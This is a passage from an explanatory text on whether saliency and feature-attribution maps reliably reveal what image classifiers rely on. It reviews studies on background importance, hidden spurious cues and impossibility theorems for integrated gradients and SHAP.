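Adhikari and colleagues also measured the share of each map's total importance that fell on the background in Xiao and colleagues' cut-and-paste pictures. This share exceeded 30% even when the background was completely black. Replacing the black with noise or a flat colour made little difference, and the result was similar for CNNs and a transformer. They conclude that the methods assign importance to pixels that carry no information.

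Some of that share may be legitimate, because black surroundings can affect a classifier and a cell just outside the object can respond to the object's edge. The share is also less striking than it sounds. Adhikari and colleagues used only pictures in which the background filled more than 30% of the area, so even a uniform map would have placed more than 30% of its total on the background.

Another of their results supports the maps. They compared a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet with one trained only on pictures from the nine broad classes. With Score-CAM, the background's share was below 40% for the first network and above 60% for the second. Random backgrounds reduced the second network's accuracy more, as in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, so it did depend more on the background. The maps therefore ranked these two networks correctly, although Moayeri and colleagues had found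 that Grad-CAM couldn't do this reliably across many networks.

### Cues that nobody suspects

The snow behind the wolves was easy to see and name. A harder test is whether maps can reveal a cue that people have no reason to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and gave one class in each collection an artificial cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background).

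They first confirmed that the networks used the cue. They added the cue to pictures that a network had assigned to other classes and counted how many it then assigned to the cue's class. They called a network faulty if more than 85% of the pictures switched to that class, and sound if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class.

They then compared maps by SSIM. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate the age of the bones:

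| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged X-rays, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and sound networks on X-rays without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Sound network on tagged X-rays, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The top row is encouraging, because someone who suspects the tag and looks at tagged X-rays will find it highlighted. The bottom row weakens this evidence somewhat, because the maps also resemble a map of the tag when the network ignores the tag, so a highlighted tag could be a false alarm. The methods did poorly with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

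The middle row represents someone who sees only X-rays without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the fault in this situation. The guided backpropagation result clearly supports this. For the other three methods, the maps of the faulty and sound networks are only weakly similar by the researchers' own rule, so they did differ. But the maps of two sound networks with different random starting weights might differ just as much, in which case the difference would not be evidence about the tag.

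In a study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. Without explanations, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned people about possible false cues. The maps seem to have made people a little more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the classifier. The median was 2 only among people who had received the warning and saw TCAV, a method that measures reliance on named concepts. The study didn't test Grad-CAM.

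Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the maps may contain the warning in a form that people can't see. They also criticise the use of SSIM because, in an artificial example, a heatmap of pure noise scored 0.965 on the test for a known cue, while a perfect heatmap scored 1.0.

Their own test replaces the person with a second classifier. For each artificial cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on pictures of simple shapes. The second classifier learned from the heatmaps of 70 networks of each kind, then sorted heatmaps from the other 60. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one collection and 99% to 100% on the other. On the second collection, it was just as accurate for pictures that didn't contain the cue and came from unrelated classes,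 although people could see nothing suspicious in those heatmaps.

This shows that heatmaps can carry information about a hidden cue. It is less useful for finding an unknown cue, because the second classifier had to learn from dozens of networks with exactly that fault, and someone who can make such networks already knows the cue.

### A proof about two common methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for some methods, no way of reading the numbers can reliably answer a simple question: what happens to the output if this feature changes a little? The theorem covers every method with two properties:

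- **Completeness:** the values for all features add up to the difference between the output for this picture and the average output for a baseline, such as a black picture.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the value it would get on its own.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. People often regard these properties as an advantage, because they give the numbers a definite meaning.

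Imagine a network whose score for "duck" depends only on the amount of water $x$, from 0 to 1. The picture has $x = 0.8$ and the baseline has no water. By completeness, the value for water must be the score at 0.8 minus the score at 0. Here are three possible networks:

| How the score changes with water | Score at 0 | Score at 0.8 | Value for water | Score at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
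| Rises to 0.8 at $x = 0.4$, then stays level | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rises to 1.2 at $x = 0.4$, then falls steadily | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

All three networks get the same value for water, 0.8, so no rule based on that value can tell them apart. But removing a little of the water lowers the score in one network, leaves it unchanged in another and raises it in the third.

The theorem generalises this example. Suppose a person uses the values to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the picture. Let sensitivity and specificity be the guaranteed rates of correct answers when one description or the other is true, in the worst case over all possible models. Then

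$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than tossing a coin.

The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its current value and the baseline lies at least partly outside the small range in question. The second is that the family of possible models is rich enough to include functions made of straight pieces, like those in the table. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition. Linear models don't, and most methods give the right answer for them.

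The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which is a reliable answer to the question if the change is small enough. It doesn't cover LIME either, or Grad-CAM, whose cells need not add up to the score. In the example, 0.8 is still exactly how much the score would fall if all the water disappeared, but it is a mistake to read it as the effect of a small change.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst case over all possible networks might not matter for the networks people train. On three collections of small pictures, integrated gradients and SHAP were little better than guessing at predicting whether raising or lowering a pixel's value would increase the output, or whether the output was sensitive to that pixel. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did no better on pictures, though they sometimes did well on tables of data. But single pixels are a hard test, since people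 usually read a heatmap by regions.

Their alternative is to change the feature and run the model again, many times if necessary. If $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change in output that matters, $\delta$ the range over which the feature varies and $\mathcal{L}$ the fastest rate at which the output can change, then $n$ random trials detect a dependence on one feature with a probability of at least

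$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{\mathcal{L}\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. This gets expensive with many features. For a watermark of ten pixels, they estimate about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. Lapuschkin and colleagues needed far fewer for the copyright tag, because they already had a suspect and could remove it whole.

Later theorems deal with correlated features, which tend to occur together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring such features one at a time can fail even for very simple functions, and suggests scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, if reeds always grow beside the water, one network may rely on the reeds and another, equally accurate, on the water. A faithful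 ranking must differ between the two networks, so it can't also be stable.

### What would make a plausible map good evidence

These results show that we can't judge whether a map is right by its appearance. A map that falls on a duck could come from a random network, from one that cannot use that part of the picture, or from one that relies on the pond. The results don't show that any particular map is wrong. The map that highlighted the copyright tag was right, and a map that falls on a duck may be right too.

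The false alarms with the hospital tag show that a surprising map isn't automatically more trustworthy. But researchers can estimate how strongly a plausible map supports the claim that the network used the object. They can train some networks to use the object and others to use the background, then count how often a method's map falls on the object in each case. Those two rates give the fraction in Bayes' rule. The result would apply only to that method, kind of network and kind of picture, and the fraction may well be close to 1 for a single object in the middle of a photograph.
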